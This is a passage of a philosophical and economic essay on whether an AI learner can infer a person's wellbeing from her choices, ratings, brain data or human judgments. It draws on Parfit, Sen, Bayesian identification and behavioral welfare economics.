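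Choices can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If a person is rational and menu-independence holds, adding an option that she doesn't take can't change which of the others she prefers. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found many cases where it does. But a person can pass this test without satisfying the assumption. Norma's choices are consistent, since they match Ruth's, and the person who always takes the candy also chooses consistently, so a learner that checks only for consistency would not detect that the assumption fails for either of them.

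The learner therefore needs knowledge of people to recognize when their choices may not reveal their wellbeing. Sen (1997) pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses. This is plausible when choosing brings guilt or envy. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for an anonymous stranger over $10 each. They may still mind getting less than the stranger. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that they might be happier if someone just gave them both $10, and refuse to choose that themselves only because they would feel worse about hurting the other person. In a study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people said they would be less satisfied with a dispute settlement when the other side got more, even if their own share was the same.

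Choices also can't reveal how a person who values making her own decisions would feel about losing that power, because she exercises it whenever she chooses. Bernheim and colleagues asked 482 people about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings from 10 to 30 percent to help with self-control. 44.0 percent thought the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3 percent thought so if the government imposed it. Some of the difference may come from dislike of the government rather than of losing the choice. Either way, a learner that saw people volunteer for the penalty and recommended it for everyone would overestimate how much it helped them. An app that locked itself every night because Mara usually accepts the lock would risk the same mistake.

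Temptation is another common reason for doubt, as the candy example shows, and so is curiosity. Someone might look up the date of her death if she could, yet be happier if she had no way to find out.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a rational person always chooses what is best *for her*. Rationality in the ordinary sense requires only that people pursue what they value consistently and without error, and as Sen's idea of commitment implies, they may value things other than their own good. So even a learner that knew all of Norma's preferences, including those about what other people decide for her, would need a further reason to treat what she prefers as what is good for her.

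Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowledge. If a person's life goes better whenever he gets what he wants, the recovery has made Parfit's life better. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers what he calls the Success Theory, a version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life.

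It is not always clear which desires are about one's own life. Parfit imagines being an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, he argues, his own life is no worse for it on the Success Theory, although he wanted the child to live. But if the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his desire to be a successful parent has failed. That desire is about his own life, so its failure is bad for him even if he never finds out. A parent who pays for her daughter's schooling may want her daughter to do well, want to be a successful parent, or both. The payments look the same in each case, and a learner could not determine from how much she wanted her daughter to do well how much of that desire to count toward her own wellbeing.

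The problem can affect ordinary policy. Cohen (2021), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes Alfred, an altruist who hates paying taxes but would gladly pay one if he knew it went to flood victims. A flood occurs that he can never learn about, and the government taxes him to help the victims. Cohen says it is philosophically unclear whether the tax makes Alfred better off, even if we know his preferences. A hedonist would say it makes him worse off, since he feels only the annoyance of paying. A desire theorist who counted his wish to help would weigh the fulfillment of that wish against the annoyance.

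Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, from *Rational Fools* (1977), affects what a learner can infer from a gift. If a donor gives from sympathy, helping others relieves her own distress, so her gift is some evidence that giving improves her life. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock 2019) examines passages in which Sen calls such behavior "in an important sense egoistic", because it may serve her own utility. If she gives from commitment, she acts on principle, and her gift is not evidence that giving improves her life. Sympathy also can't explain how the stranger's cure might benefit Parfit, because he never learns of it.

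Peacock argues that the learner can't tell the two motives apart by checking whether the donor felt better afterward, because commitment is distinguished by the person's reason for acting, not by how she expects the act to affect her welfare. Someone who gives on principle may also enjoy having given, and that enjoyment may be good for her. But it isn't why she gave, so the size of the gift is a poor measure of her enjoyment.

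Changing the definition of "preference" doesn't avoid the problem. *Amartya Sen's commitments* describes someone who acts on commitment as choosing an outcome she doesn't subjectively prefer, so her choice is not evidence of her preference. In Hausman's broader sense, which also counts her principles, she does prefer that outcome, but her preference is not evidence of her wellbeing.

One could instead make an assumption about what people basically want. Bernheim and colleagues assume that people basically want only certain states of mind, even when what happens to others causes those states. If this is right, nobody has a basic desire like Parfit's for a cure he will never hear of. They acknowledge that the assumption is contentious. It excludes anything a person never learns about, including much of what people say they want for their children.

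### Three gaps between choice and wellbeing

Suppose a learner watches a woman divide $10 equally with a friend. She might have misread the rules and thought she couldn't keep more. She might have understood them and, like Norma, shared only because the decision was hers. Or she might want her friend to have half no matter who decides, but want it for the friend's sake, and be no better off herself when it happens. To infer her wellbeing, the learner needs to know how reliably she pursues what she values, how having a choice affects her, and how much of what she values is a good life for herself.

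Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. If the learner has established that the chooser made no mistake, it still can't tell whether she is Norma or Ruth. If it also knows that she would want an equal split whoever decided, it still doesn't know whether the split is good for her. And even if it could establish that Mara cared only about herself and that menus made no difference to her, it still wouldn't know whether her late nights were lapses.

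It can even be hard to tell from choices which gap is responsible. Kőszegi and Rabin compare the person who keeps her candy because throwing it out would feel like weakness with one who keeps it because she wrongly expects to resist it easily. Both would be better off if someone took the candy away, and in simple settings they make identical choices. But only the second is mistaken. If she learned how strong the temptation would be, she might get rid of the candy herself. The first already knows and would still keep it.

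## Whether more data can supply the missing assumption

To infer Mara's wellbeing, a learner needs a *bridging assumption*, a premise about which of her choices, ratings or bodily signals count as evidence of it, and how. Her choices alone do not determine which bridging assumption is correct. But a learner could also have other data, including scans of her brain and the opinions of everyone who has written about sleep. It might therefore treat the bridging assumption as another unknown, start with several candidates, and use the data to choose between them.

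### Credences that never move

In Bayesian statistics, the learner gives each hypothesis a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. When data come in, it multiplies each credence by the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A hypothesis gains credence if the data were more probable under it than under its rivals. If the data were equally probable under all of them, the credences stay the same.

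Suppose the learner has three hypotheses about Mara. It has credence 0.5 that only her choices at noon count, which would make sleep better for her. It has credence 0.3 that only her choices at night count, which would make watching better. It has credence 0.2 that only her ratings count, with evening and morning ratings weighted equally, which would make watching and sleeping tie at 5.5.

The learner also expects her to watch on 80 percent of unlocked nights. The probability of any particular sequence of eight nights of watching and two of sleep is then 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. This probability is the same under all three hypotheses, because they predict the same behavior and differ in what that behavior is evidence of. The learner therefore multiplies their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by the same number, and rescaling gives the original probabilities again. After ten thousand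 nights that number is far smaller, but it cancels in the same way and the learner's probabilities still don't change.

Compare this with the hypothesis that Mara underestimates how tired she will be. Each night she predicts the next day's tiredness in the app, and the next day she reports how tired she is. Suppose the learner takes her answers at face value and assumes she will be more tired than she predicted on 80 percent of days if she underestimates, and on 50 percent if she doesn't. It starts with a credence of 0.5 in the hypothesis. If she is more tired than predicted on eight of the first ten days, those answers are 6.9 times as probable if she underestimates, so the credence rises to 0.87. After a hundred days in the same proportions, the odds that she underestimates are more than 200 million to one.

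In an unidentified model, there are always some quantities about which a Bayesian learner believes exactly the same after seeing the data as before. Econometricians have long known this, and Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, concluded that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, recall Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that unidentified quantities cause a Bayesian no real difficulty. A learner that starts with credences will end with credences, so it always has an answer. But as Joseph Kadane observed in 1974, identification depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, which is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else.

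This makes the learner's answers easy to misread. It would assign the same probability, 0.5, to sleep being better for Mara before the first night and after ten thousand nights, but a reader who sees only the later figure could mistake it for a finding.

More nights of data do help the learner determine which answers remain possible. The learner can estimate Mara's average ratings precisely, but depending on the weight given to the evening rating, watching could still score anywhere from 2 points lower than sleeping to 2 points higher. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) describes the same pattern in general. As data accumulate, credence concentrates on the set of values that fit them, and any preference for one value within that set comes from the researcher's prior beliefs.

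### When the credences do move

A learner's credence in an untestable assumption can still change when data arrive. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives an example from a survey of HIV infection. Of 787 people who gave blood, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had no recorded result. If the people with missing results are infected at the same rate as the others, about 6.9 percent of the whole group are infected. If all 36 are infected, the figure is 11.2 percent. The data cannot confirm that the rates are the same, but when Gustafson starts with a credence of 0.5 in that assumption, the data raise it to 0.79.

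The credence rises because of how Gustafson sets up the two hypotheses. With the assumption, he treats every possible share of missing results as equally likely. Without it, he treats all ways of dividing people into four groups (positive or negative, recorded or missing) as equally likely, which makes a very small share of missing results improbable. Only 4.6 percent were missing, so the data are 3.7 times as probable with the assumption as without it. But the share of missing results is no evidence of whether people with missing results are infected more often than the rest. In a large survey with half the results missing, the same calculation would lower the credence to 0.4. If Gustafson had assigned the same probabilities to the share of missing results under both hypotheses, the credence would have stayed at 0.5.

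A learner can connect its beliefs about Mara in the same way. For example, it might treat a choice based on a bad forecast as poor evidence of what is good for the chooser. Its credence that only her noon choices count could then be 0.7 if she underestimates her tiredness and 0.3 if she doesn't. While it thinks both equally likely, its overall credence is the average, 0.5, as before. As her answers show that she underestimates her tiredness, that credence rises toward 0.7.

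Another learner might assume that worrying about tomorrow distorts people's sense of what they enjoy, so Mara chooses better at night if she forgets how tired she will be. Her answers about tiredness would then lower the learner's credence in the noon choices from 0.5 toward 0.3.

| What counts as evidence | What is better for Mara | Credence at first | After many days, no connection | After many days, if bad forecasts discredit a choice | After many days, if worry discredits a choice |
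|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices at noon | Sleeping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Choices at night | Watching | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both ratings equally | No difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These learners all have the same data but end up with different credences because they started with different views about how a forecast affects the standing of a choice. Those views are bridging assumptions too. Most people would probably find the view about bad forecasts more sensible, but Mara's answers cannot favor it over its rival, because both learners predict the same answers from her.

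Florens and Simoni explain why the credences stop changing. Data can change a learner's belief about an unidentified quantity if the learner's prior connects that quantity to an identified one. Once the learner knows the identified quantity, more data have no effect. A learner could connect the two completely by deciding in advance that only the noon choices count if Mara underestimates her tiredness and only the night choices count if she doesn't. Her answers would then show which is true. In models with a fixed number of parameters, Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification "completely artificial". They find that it arises more naturally in some models of how people vary, but it still depends on how the prior connects the two quantities.

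### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a learner that knows only what a person would do. Two people could do the same thing for different reasons, and a learner that could also observe their thinking might be able to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of this from poker.

Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he does have them, and hope to flatter him by losing. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two aims are opposites in this hand.

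Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine Alice as a computer program and write two versions. The money-seeking program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The love-seeking program estimates her chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but someone who could read the code would know which Alice was playing. For a human Alice, we could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already make many normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people's behavior.

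Reading the code requires assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nothing in a brain is labeled. Anyone reading the code also assumes that Alice wants whatever her program steers her toward. A woman who wanted to lose, but had the comparison backwards, could run the money-seeking program. Hardly anyone would believe this about Alice, but it has a similar structure to the discounting account of Mara, in which what steers her at night is not what she values.

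Neuroscientists have found something like two programs in the brain. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. The terms are in quotation marks because neither state has to be conscious. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, as human infants do, and researchers use such reactions to measure "liking". Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still showed normal "liking" when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without "liking" it more.

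Similar splits occur in people. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too low for them to feel any effect. They said that both buttons gave only a placebo and that they sampled them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

If a scanner found strong "wanting" and weak "liking" each time Mara started another video, a hedonist would conclude that her late nights are poor evidence of what is good for her. A desire theorist would have to decide whether this urge is the kind of desire that matters for wellbeing. Many would say it isn't, but they would be relying on their view of wellbeing, since the scan shows only that she has the urge.

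Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, offers an interpretation of the same evidence in which "liking" need not be the state that counts. An animal tastes food at once, but its gut takes so much longer to detect how nutritious the food is that it is hard to learn which action was responsible. Dayan proposes that "liking" is a quick first guess at the food's long-run worth, which the brain can cancel later, while "wanting" follows the gut's later signal.

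One of Dayan's simulated foods is very sweet but has no nutritional value. The animal gets a provisional 2 points when it tastes the food and loses them later, for a total of 0. Another food isn't sweet but is nutritious, so it scores 0 at first and 2 later. Dayan holds that nutrition should determine the animal's choice when taste and nutrition disagree. A hedonist could accept this whole account and still think the sweet food was better for the animal while it lasted, because losing the points later doesn't undo the pleasure.

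This division may also matter less in ordinary life than in the laboratory. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally corresponds to the reward's value, and that the exceptions often involve drugs or other interference with the dopamine system. If so, Mara may well enjoy her videos about as much as she wants them. The learner would still have to weigh that enjoyment against how she feels the next morning.

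Brain measurements also depend on self-reports, which they might seem to replace. *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions* compared brain scans with people's own ratings to identify regions that track wanting and liking. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* interprets a brain signal after a delivery of juice as liking, although the researchers did not ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice. They acknowledge that this interpretation rests on earlier studies that linked the same region to ratings. So a learner that relies on scans because they matched people's ratings has already assumed that the ratings are evidence of wellbeing.

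Brain data can still answer some questions that choices can't. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers two theories of why teenagers take up smoking. In one, they are following a consistent long-term plan, and in the other, cues such as the sight of a cigarette distort their choices. Both predict the same smoking behavior, the same responses to expected price changes and the same stated wish to quit. Zhu proves that brain measurements can distinguish two such theories if the theories predict different brain signals for the same choices and certain assumptions hold about how the brain encodes those signals. Existing studies of teenagers do not meet these conditions, but better ones might. In principle, the same method could distinguish the discounting and changing-tastes accounts of Mara.

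But Zhu also shows that neither choices nor brain data identify the *welfare criterion*, the standard by which an analyst counts one outcome as better for a person than another. The criterion plays no part in producing the person's choices or brain signals, so the data are equally probable whichever criterion is right. The learner's credences about the criterion therefore stay the same, as they did for the three hypotheses about Mara.

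In one of Zhu's models, a person acts on a weighted mixture of long-run and short-run utility. Suppose a scanner could measure both in Mara, and it showed that sleep is better by 2 points in the long run and watching is better by 4 in the short run. At night she gives the two equal weight, so watching comes out 1 point ahead and she stays up. The learner would then know exactly why she stays up, but it would still have to decide whether to judge her evening by the long-run utility, the short-run utility or the mixture. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* makes the same point about someone who decides to smoke a cigarette but would be better off without it. Even if we could measure pleasure accurately, we would need a separate value judgment to say that pleasure is what is good.

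### Learning from human judgments

A learner could instead ask people which of Mara's choices are mistakes. Suppose the makers of the video app show her evenings to a hundred people, and ninety label the late nights as mistakes. With enough of these labels, a system could predict how people would label other evenings, without anyone having to define what counts as a mistake.

The system would then have learned that about 90 percent of people call Mara's late nights mistakes. To conclude that they *are* mistakes, it must also assume that people's judgments on such matters are mostly right, or that it should defer to them anyway. The labels can't support this assumption. People may be able to recognize a lapse, or they may share a prejudice against screens. If both explanations make ninety such labels out of a hundred equally probable, the labels give the system no reason to favor either explanation.

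Labels are also a kind of behavior. Someone who labels a late night as a mistake may believe it was one, may be guessing what the company wants to hear, or may be clicking quickly to finish the job. To infer what people think from their labels, the learner needs assumptions about how people turn their opinions into labels, which are the same kind of assumptions about a planner that it lacked for Mara.

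The learner must also decide whose judgments to use and when to collect them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they have blind spots about their own biases. If Mara calls her late nights a mistake after a question about work and a pleasure after a question about hobbies, more answers will show how large the effect is but not which order brings out her real opinion.

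Language models offer a cheaper source of human judgments, because they are trained on text that contains a vast number of them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes what an agent might want and estimates how likely each action would be if the agent wanted it. The system then infers the agent's preferences from its actions using Bayes' rule. The language model's estimates supply the link between preferences and actions that Armstrong and Mindermann identified as missing.

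The assumption about the planner comes from the people who wrote the text. The researchers compare the system with a model that calculates the agent's likely preferences directly, which requires them to first specify how preferences lead to actions. A close match would therefore show that the language model makes much the same assumption as the researchers.

A language model would probably generate advice that Mara should get more sleep, because people often write that they regret staying up too late and seldom that they regret going to bed on time. This pattern may reflect long experience of what is good for people. It may also reflect what people think they ought to say about screens and sleep, which was one explanation of Mara's choices at noon. Training on more text of the same kind would help the model predict what people write, but it would not rule out either explanation.

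To test the model against data on wellbeing, researchers must first choose a measure of wellbeing. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that language models can predict people's wellbeing, though not equally well everywhere. But even perfect predictions would give no independent reason to trust the chosen measure. Similarly, Zhu holds that when AI systems are trained on which responses people prefer, using the resulting reward signal as a stand-in for what is good for the user requires an argument.

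The learner might try to get that argument from people as well, by asking them whose judgments it should defer to. If most of them say it should trust sleep scientists, it has learned another fact about people's opinions, and it still needs a premise about why those opinions should settle whom to trust. It could ask about that premise too, but each answer would raise the same question, so at some point it has to accept a premise that it did not derive from the answers. That premise may be a very good one. Many people would defend deferring to a person's own considered judgment, for example, but they would do so by giving reasons, such as respect for her or her knowledge of her own life, and a count of how many people agree would not replace those reasons.

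### Why people can read one another

These difficulties can seem unreal because people regularly work out what others want, which they could hardly do if inferring values from behavior were impossible. For example, when a friend goes quiet after losing a game, we know she wanted to win, and she will often admit it if asked.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Since people make these judgments and often agree, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which could come from our common biology or from upbringing, would explain why two strangers who watch Mara give similar accounts of what she wants. They would also explain why Mara agrees with the strangers, if she uses the same assumptions to interpret herself.

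Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two bathroom scales from the same faulty batch will show the same wrong weight. A scale from another maker would reveal the fault, but we have no other kind of observer to consult about Mara. If we had one and it disagreed with us, we would not know whether to believe it.

The rival accounts of Mara all predict the same behavior, so it also doesn't help that people's readings of one another lead to good predictions. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences to someone to predict what they will do and attributing them to satisfy those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, serves the first purpose. Someone who wants to help Mara has the second purpose, for which a correct prediction is not enough.

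People's success at understanding one another might be evidence of more than predictive skill. Parents who misjudged what was good for their children would often have seen them sicken or die, so natural selection or culture may have favored accurate judgments. This is plausible for hunger and injury. But it supports our shared assumptions only to the extent that what helps children survive is also good for them, which is another bridging assumption. The argument also offers little help with Mara, because her videos are unlikely to affect her survival.

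### If nearly everyone shares the premise

A defender of learning from data could accept all of this but deny that it matters much, because every inference relies on some premise that the data did not supply. Someone who expects bread to nourish her tomorrow because it always has assumes that the future will resemble the past. Her past meals support that assumption only if she already accepts it, yet nobody denies that she has learned that bread is nourishing.

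In the same way, nearly everyone accepts that agony is bad for the person who suffers it, and that someone who drinks poison believing it to be medicine has made a mistake. A learner that relied on these premises would be as well justified as most science. It could dismiss the hypothesis that Mara is anti-greedy, always doing what she values least, as readily as we dismiss the idea that bread will be poisonous tomorrow. If it can learn such premises from human judgments, engineers do not need to derive them.

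The defender can also argue that words like "want", "mistake" and "good for" get their meaning from how people use them. If someone agreed with us about every fact of a person's agony but insisted that the agony was good for her in itself, we would suspect that he didn't understand "good for". On this view, people's agreement about clear cases is evidence for the premise and also helps to fix what "good for" means. A learner trained on enough human judgments would then have the concept in the only way anyone has it.

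This argument is strong where people do agree. It excludes the degenerate accounts of Mara and the negations of the sensible ones, which no appeal to simplicity could do. It also lets a learner draw a lot from ordinary data. If the videos give her headaches, for example, a learner can find that out and count it against them. But people agree less about the questions that remain open. Nearly everyone would grant that a pleasant evening and a good morning are both good for Mara. They are much less likely to agree on how much weight to give the evening, and whether watching is better for her depends on that weight.

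People would also detect a false shared premise about bread more easily than one about wellbeing. If bread stopped being nourishing, people would go hungry and soon notice. If people gave too much weight to Mara's mornings, her choices, ratings and brain signals would be the same as they are now. Someone might still correct the error by showing that it conflicts with something else people believe, such as that an hour of pleasure is worth as much at midnight as at noon. That argument would rely on another premise, and it could persuade people without any new data about Mara.

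Whether a system can learn the bridging assumption depends on what "learn" means. A system can pick up the assumption from people, as a child picks up a language from those around her. But to learn that a bridge is safe, an inspector needs a method that would have given a different result if the bridge were unsafe. A system trained on human judgments would have arrived at a different assumption only if people had judged differently. If late nights were good for Mara but everyone, including Mara, believed they were bad, the system would conclude that they were bad, and further training on the same beliefs would make it more confident.

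## Assumptions that turn choices into evidence of wellbeing

Economists who advise governments on taxes, pensions or insurance have to judge whether a policy would make people better off, even though they know that people's choices often conflict. To do this, they need a bridging assumption from choices to wellbeing. The field of *behavioral welfare economics* tries to make these judgments while still relying mainly on choices. Some of its methods require few assumptions but leave many comparisons undecided, while others reach definite answers by assuming more.

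### Counting choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a method that requires very little psychology. It uses what a person would choose from each menu under each *frame*. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as the time of day or which option is the default, that changes behavior without changing the options. The analyst first selects a *welfare-relevant domain*, the choices that will count. The method then ranks option x as better for the person than option y if she never chooses y in that domain when x is available.

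Suppose Jack takes tea or coffee depending on which the waiter mentions first, but never takes water when he could have either. The method then counts both tea and coffee as better for him than water, but doesn't rank them against each other.

Bernheim and Rangel assume that the domain includes every finite menu and that people always choose something, so these rankings can't be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, Jack couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would have a better one on the menu. Their method also never ranks another option above x if Jack picks x from a menu in the domain that contains both. They prove that any other method with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

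The premise is that a choice in the domain deserves respect because it is a choice, whatever the reason for it. Suppose a woman always gives up her bus seat out of duty. The premise then implies that standing is better for her than sitting.

In the simplified version of Mara's behavior, she always watches at night and always takes the lock at noon, so the method ranks neither watching nor sleeping as better. It ranks watching as better if the analyst removes her noon choices from the domain, and sleeping as better if the analyst removes her night choices instead. Removing choices can only add rankings, since it leaves fewer choices to contradict them. But in the original data she slept on two of the ten unlocked nights, so even the night choices conflict. To rank watching as better, the analyst would also need a reason to discount those two nights.

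Some people would exclude Mara's night choices because she makes them when she is tempted, while others would exclude her noon choices because people don't properly appreciate a pleasure from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone can't settle which ones to exclude. In 2016, Bernheim wondered whether economists who always favor the long view are just "successful workaholics" who think everyone should be more like them.

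The learner can't settle which of Mara's choices count by asking her, though that might seem fairer. If asked at breakfast, she answers from a distance, as she does at noon, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made from a distance. Her answer is also another choice. Adding it to the domain leaves the old conflicts in place and can create new ones, and the learner would need a reason to rank it above her other choices.

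The analyst must also decide what is a frame and what is part of an option. If "videos chosen at noon" and "videos chosen at night" were different options, Mara's choices would not conflict. But an app that chose for her would then be giving her "videos chosen by the app", which she has never had the chance to accept or refuse. No one choosing on her behalf could use her choices as a guide, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating the circumstances of choosing as frames. This sets aside the possibility that having a choice itself affects how well off she is.

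### Reasons for leaving choices out

Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for disregarding a choice as evidence of wellbeing is that the person misperceived their options. Suppose someone chooses x when they hear a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. We would trust the first choice more if we learned that the room was dark, or if a brain scan showed damage to their vision. In their earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward when the user sees cues associated with the drug. They would therefore ignore choices made near those cues.

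Another approach is to keep large, consistent patterns of choice and ignore isolated exceptions. But it is difficult to decide how large a pattern must be, because any single choice is consistent with itself. In the simplified version, Mara's choices at noon are perfectly consistent, and so are her choices at night.

Applied economists regularly exclude some choices when they measure welfare, as Rees-Jones (2024) explains in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*. American price tags usually leave out sales tax, and Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers respond less to the tax than to an equal increase in the posted price. Their analysis uses responses to posted prices to measure what the goods are worth to shoppers, and responses to the tax only to predict what shoppers will buy. This assumes that shoppers process posted prices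 correctly, which is easy to accept because those prices are printed on the shelf.

A similar premise about health insurance is more open to dispute. In a study that Rees-Jones describes, employees of a large American firm behaved as if changing plans cost them about $2,000. Some kept their plan even after another had become better for them whatever happened to their health. The study treated the $2,000 as a mistake and excluded it when measuring their welfare. Under that assumption, moving an employee to a plan that saves her $1,500 makes her $1,500 better off, but if her reluctance reflects $2,000 of real trouble and worry, the move makes her $500 worse off. A cost that large is hard to explain by paperwork alone, which supports the exclusion, but the analyst is still judging how much the change could reasonably bother someone.

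### What defaults conceal

To use Bernheim and Rangel's method, an analyst must know what each person would choose under several frames, but usually observes each person under only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, avoid this problem by comparing groups of people, using the share who choose an option under each of two frames.

Suppose an employer assigns new staff at random to one of two pension schemes. In the first, staff stay out unless they sign up, and 40 percent enroll. In the second, they are enrolled unless they opt out, and 90 percent stay in. Assume that the default doesn't change which outcome anyone prefers, and that nobody enrolls only when the default is to stay out. Everyone who signs up under the first scheme would then also stay in under the second, and everyone who opts out of the second would also stay out of the first.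 So about 40 percent of staff would enroll under either scheme, 10 percent would stay out under either, and the other 50 percent would follow the default.

| Group | Share of staff | When the default is out | When the default is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enroll | 40% | Enroll | Enroll |
| Never enroll | 10% | Stay out | Stay out |
| Follow the default | 50% | Stay out | Enroll |

Goldin and Reck then assume that people who choose the same thing under both defaults prefer what they choose. Half the staff choose consistently, and 40 percent of the staff enroll under either default, so 80 percent of the consistent choosers prefer enrollment. The other half follow the default, so their choices don't show which option they prefer. The share of the whole staff who prefer enrollment could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of that half prefer it, to 90 percent, if all of them do, and observing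 more employees would not narrow this range.

The 80 percent figure applies to the whole staff only if those who follow the default have the same preferences, on average, as those who don't. An analyst could relax this assumption by comparing similar people. Suppose that 90 percent of consistent choosers who plan to stay at the firm prefer enrollment, but only 30 percent of those who plan to leave soon do. If half of the default-followers plan to leave soon, and both leavers and stayers have the same preferences as the consistent choosers with the same plans, then 60 percent of the followers prefer enrollment. The share for the whole staff is then 70 percent. But the analyst still has to assume that default-followers and consistent choosers with the same plans don't differ in other ways related to their preferences.

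In Goldin and Reck's own data on pension enrollment, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enroll, so relying on the 80 percent figure would be risky in a case like theirs. Under assumptions they consider plausible, they concluded that most employees preferred to participate, though those likely to leave within two years were less inclined to. They also suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that makes people more likely to follow a default without changing what they prefer. The people whose behavior changes would then provide evidence about the preferences of some of those who follow the default.

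The other assumptions matter too. If some people defy the default, the same enrollment figures could come from 30 percent who always enroll, 60 percent who follow the default and 10 percent who defy it, and the possible range widens to 30 to 100 percent. If those who never enroll all overestimate what the pension costs them, they make the same mistake under both defaults, so their choices are consistent and the method would count them as preferences.

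### Learning about a mistake from coin flips

A learner that knew exactly what mistake someone was making could correct for it. Kőszegi and Rabin show how it might discover the mistake from choices, starting with a case where the person's goal is obvious. In their invented example, a woman bets on the next flip of a fair coin.

| Flips she has just seen | The bet she chooses | The bet she turns down |
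|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |
| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |

When she has seen no flips, she takes the bet with the higher total, as she should with a fair coin. After three heads, she accepts a lower total to get the larger prize on tails. If she wants to maximize her average winnings and thinks the chance of tails is *q*, then 85 + 35*q* must exceed 120 − 30*q*, so *q* must be above 0.54. After three tails, she leans toward heads. She seems to believe the *gambler's fallacy*, that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

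The learner can now use this belief to find out which fruit she prefers. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and chooses one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She expects tails, so she has given up some fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges. If she thought the coin was fair, her choice would make no sense, because the bet she turned down offers the same chance of each fruit and more of it. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she prefers oranges to apples and would choose oranges if no coin were involved.

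They can also show when her mistake costs her money. After three heads, her bet on this coin pays $102.50 on average. A new coin has slightly smaller prizes, and she can choose either a bet that pays $120 on heads and $89 on tails or one that pays $84 on heads and $120 on tails. Having seen no flips of that coin, she would take the first bet, which averages $104.50, so the new coin would be better for her. But given a choice between the coins, she might stick with the old one because she thinks she can predict it.

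All of this assumes that earlier flips don't affect how much she wants money. Without that assumption, she could be perfectly rational and enjoy betting on tails after heads and heads after tails. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this account would fit her choices equally well. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is psychologically more reasonable and predicts what she will do in new cases.

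Their premise about money is about as safe as such a premise can be. For Mara, the learner would need an equally obvious preference that revealed her mistake about sleep. Some real cases fall between these extremes. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which people with long-standing heroin addictions could pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Participants offered less if they had recently had a dose than if they were craving one. Since the future situation was the same, this suggests that even experienced users underestimate cravings they don't currently feel.

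Even if we agree on how someone chooses, we may not be able to tell which part of that account represents her good, as in Zhu's example of long-run and short-run utility. Bernheim imagines economists who agree that people consider only the options that pass a threshold on one scale, then pick the one that scores highest on another. One economist says that people pick the most eye-catching option that is good enough, while another says that they pick the best option that is eye-catching enough.

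### Defining a mistake

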